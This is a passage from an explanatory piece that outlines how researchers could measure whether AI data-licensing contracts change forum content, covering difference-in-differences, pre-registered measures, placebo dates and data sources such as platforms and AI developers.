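(12 − 5) − (6 − 3) = 4 percentage points.

Comparing home-repair threads with poetry threads removes changes that affected the licensed forum equally, such as a new posting form. Subtracting the same difference on the unlicensed forum removes changes that affected home-repair communities everywhere. Someone who looked only at the licensed home-repair threads would have attributed all 12 points to the contract.

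Chatbots and search engines could still affect the two home-repair communities differently, so the researchers should match communities on how much of their traffic came from search before the contract and how many of their old questions a chatbot could answer. If the contract itself led people to read answers in a chatbot instead of visiting the community, adjusting for traffic after the contract would remove part of the contract's effect. It would be better to report the results both with and without that adjustment.

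Comparing two forums would not be enough, however many threads they had, because something else might have affected the licensed forum in the month its contract began. A dozen or more platforms with contracts starting at different times would be much better. The "before" period should begin well before each platform started looking for buyers, since the platform might have changed its content to win the contract.

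The researchers should publish their measures before looking at the results. Otherwise they could try many and report the one that fitted. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Four measures might be enough:

- the share of new threads that open with a summary
- the share of all views that go to frequently fetched subjects
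- the share of posts removed within 30 days
- how useful readers find a sample of threads, when they do not know the forum or the date

The readers' ratings would help show whether a change made the content better for buyers but worse for readers. The researchers could also repeat the calculation with a false contract date, one year before the real one. A large effect at that date would suggest that the communities had already been diverging.

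Platforms have data on views, removals and search visits, and they know their contract dates and payment formulas. AI developers know which pages their systems fetched. TollBit and Cloudflare could supply some of these counts for the sites they serve, if the sites agreed. Without cooperation from these companies, outsiders could save new posts and public rules as they appeared, but could only guess at views and fetches.

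The study would probably find nothing under a flat fee, and it could not prove why managers made a change. Internal documents would be better evidence of motive, and a lawsuit might make some of them public.

Google and OpenAI could start a simpler version now, because they have been receiving Reddit's posts since 2024. They could track how the mix of subjects, the length of posts and the deletion rate have changed, and compare the results with those from forums that have no contract. Monthly counts would be enough for most of this, so the companies would not have to keep posts that users later deleted.
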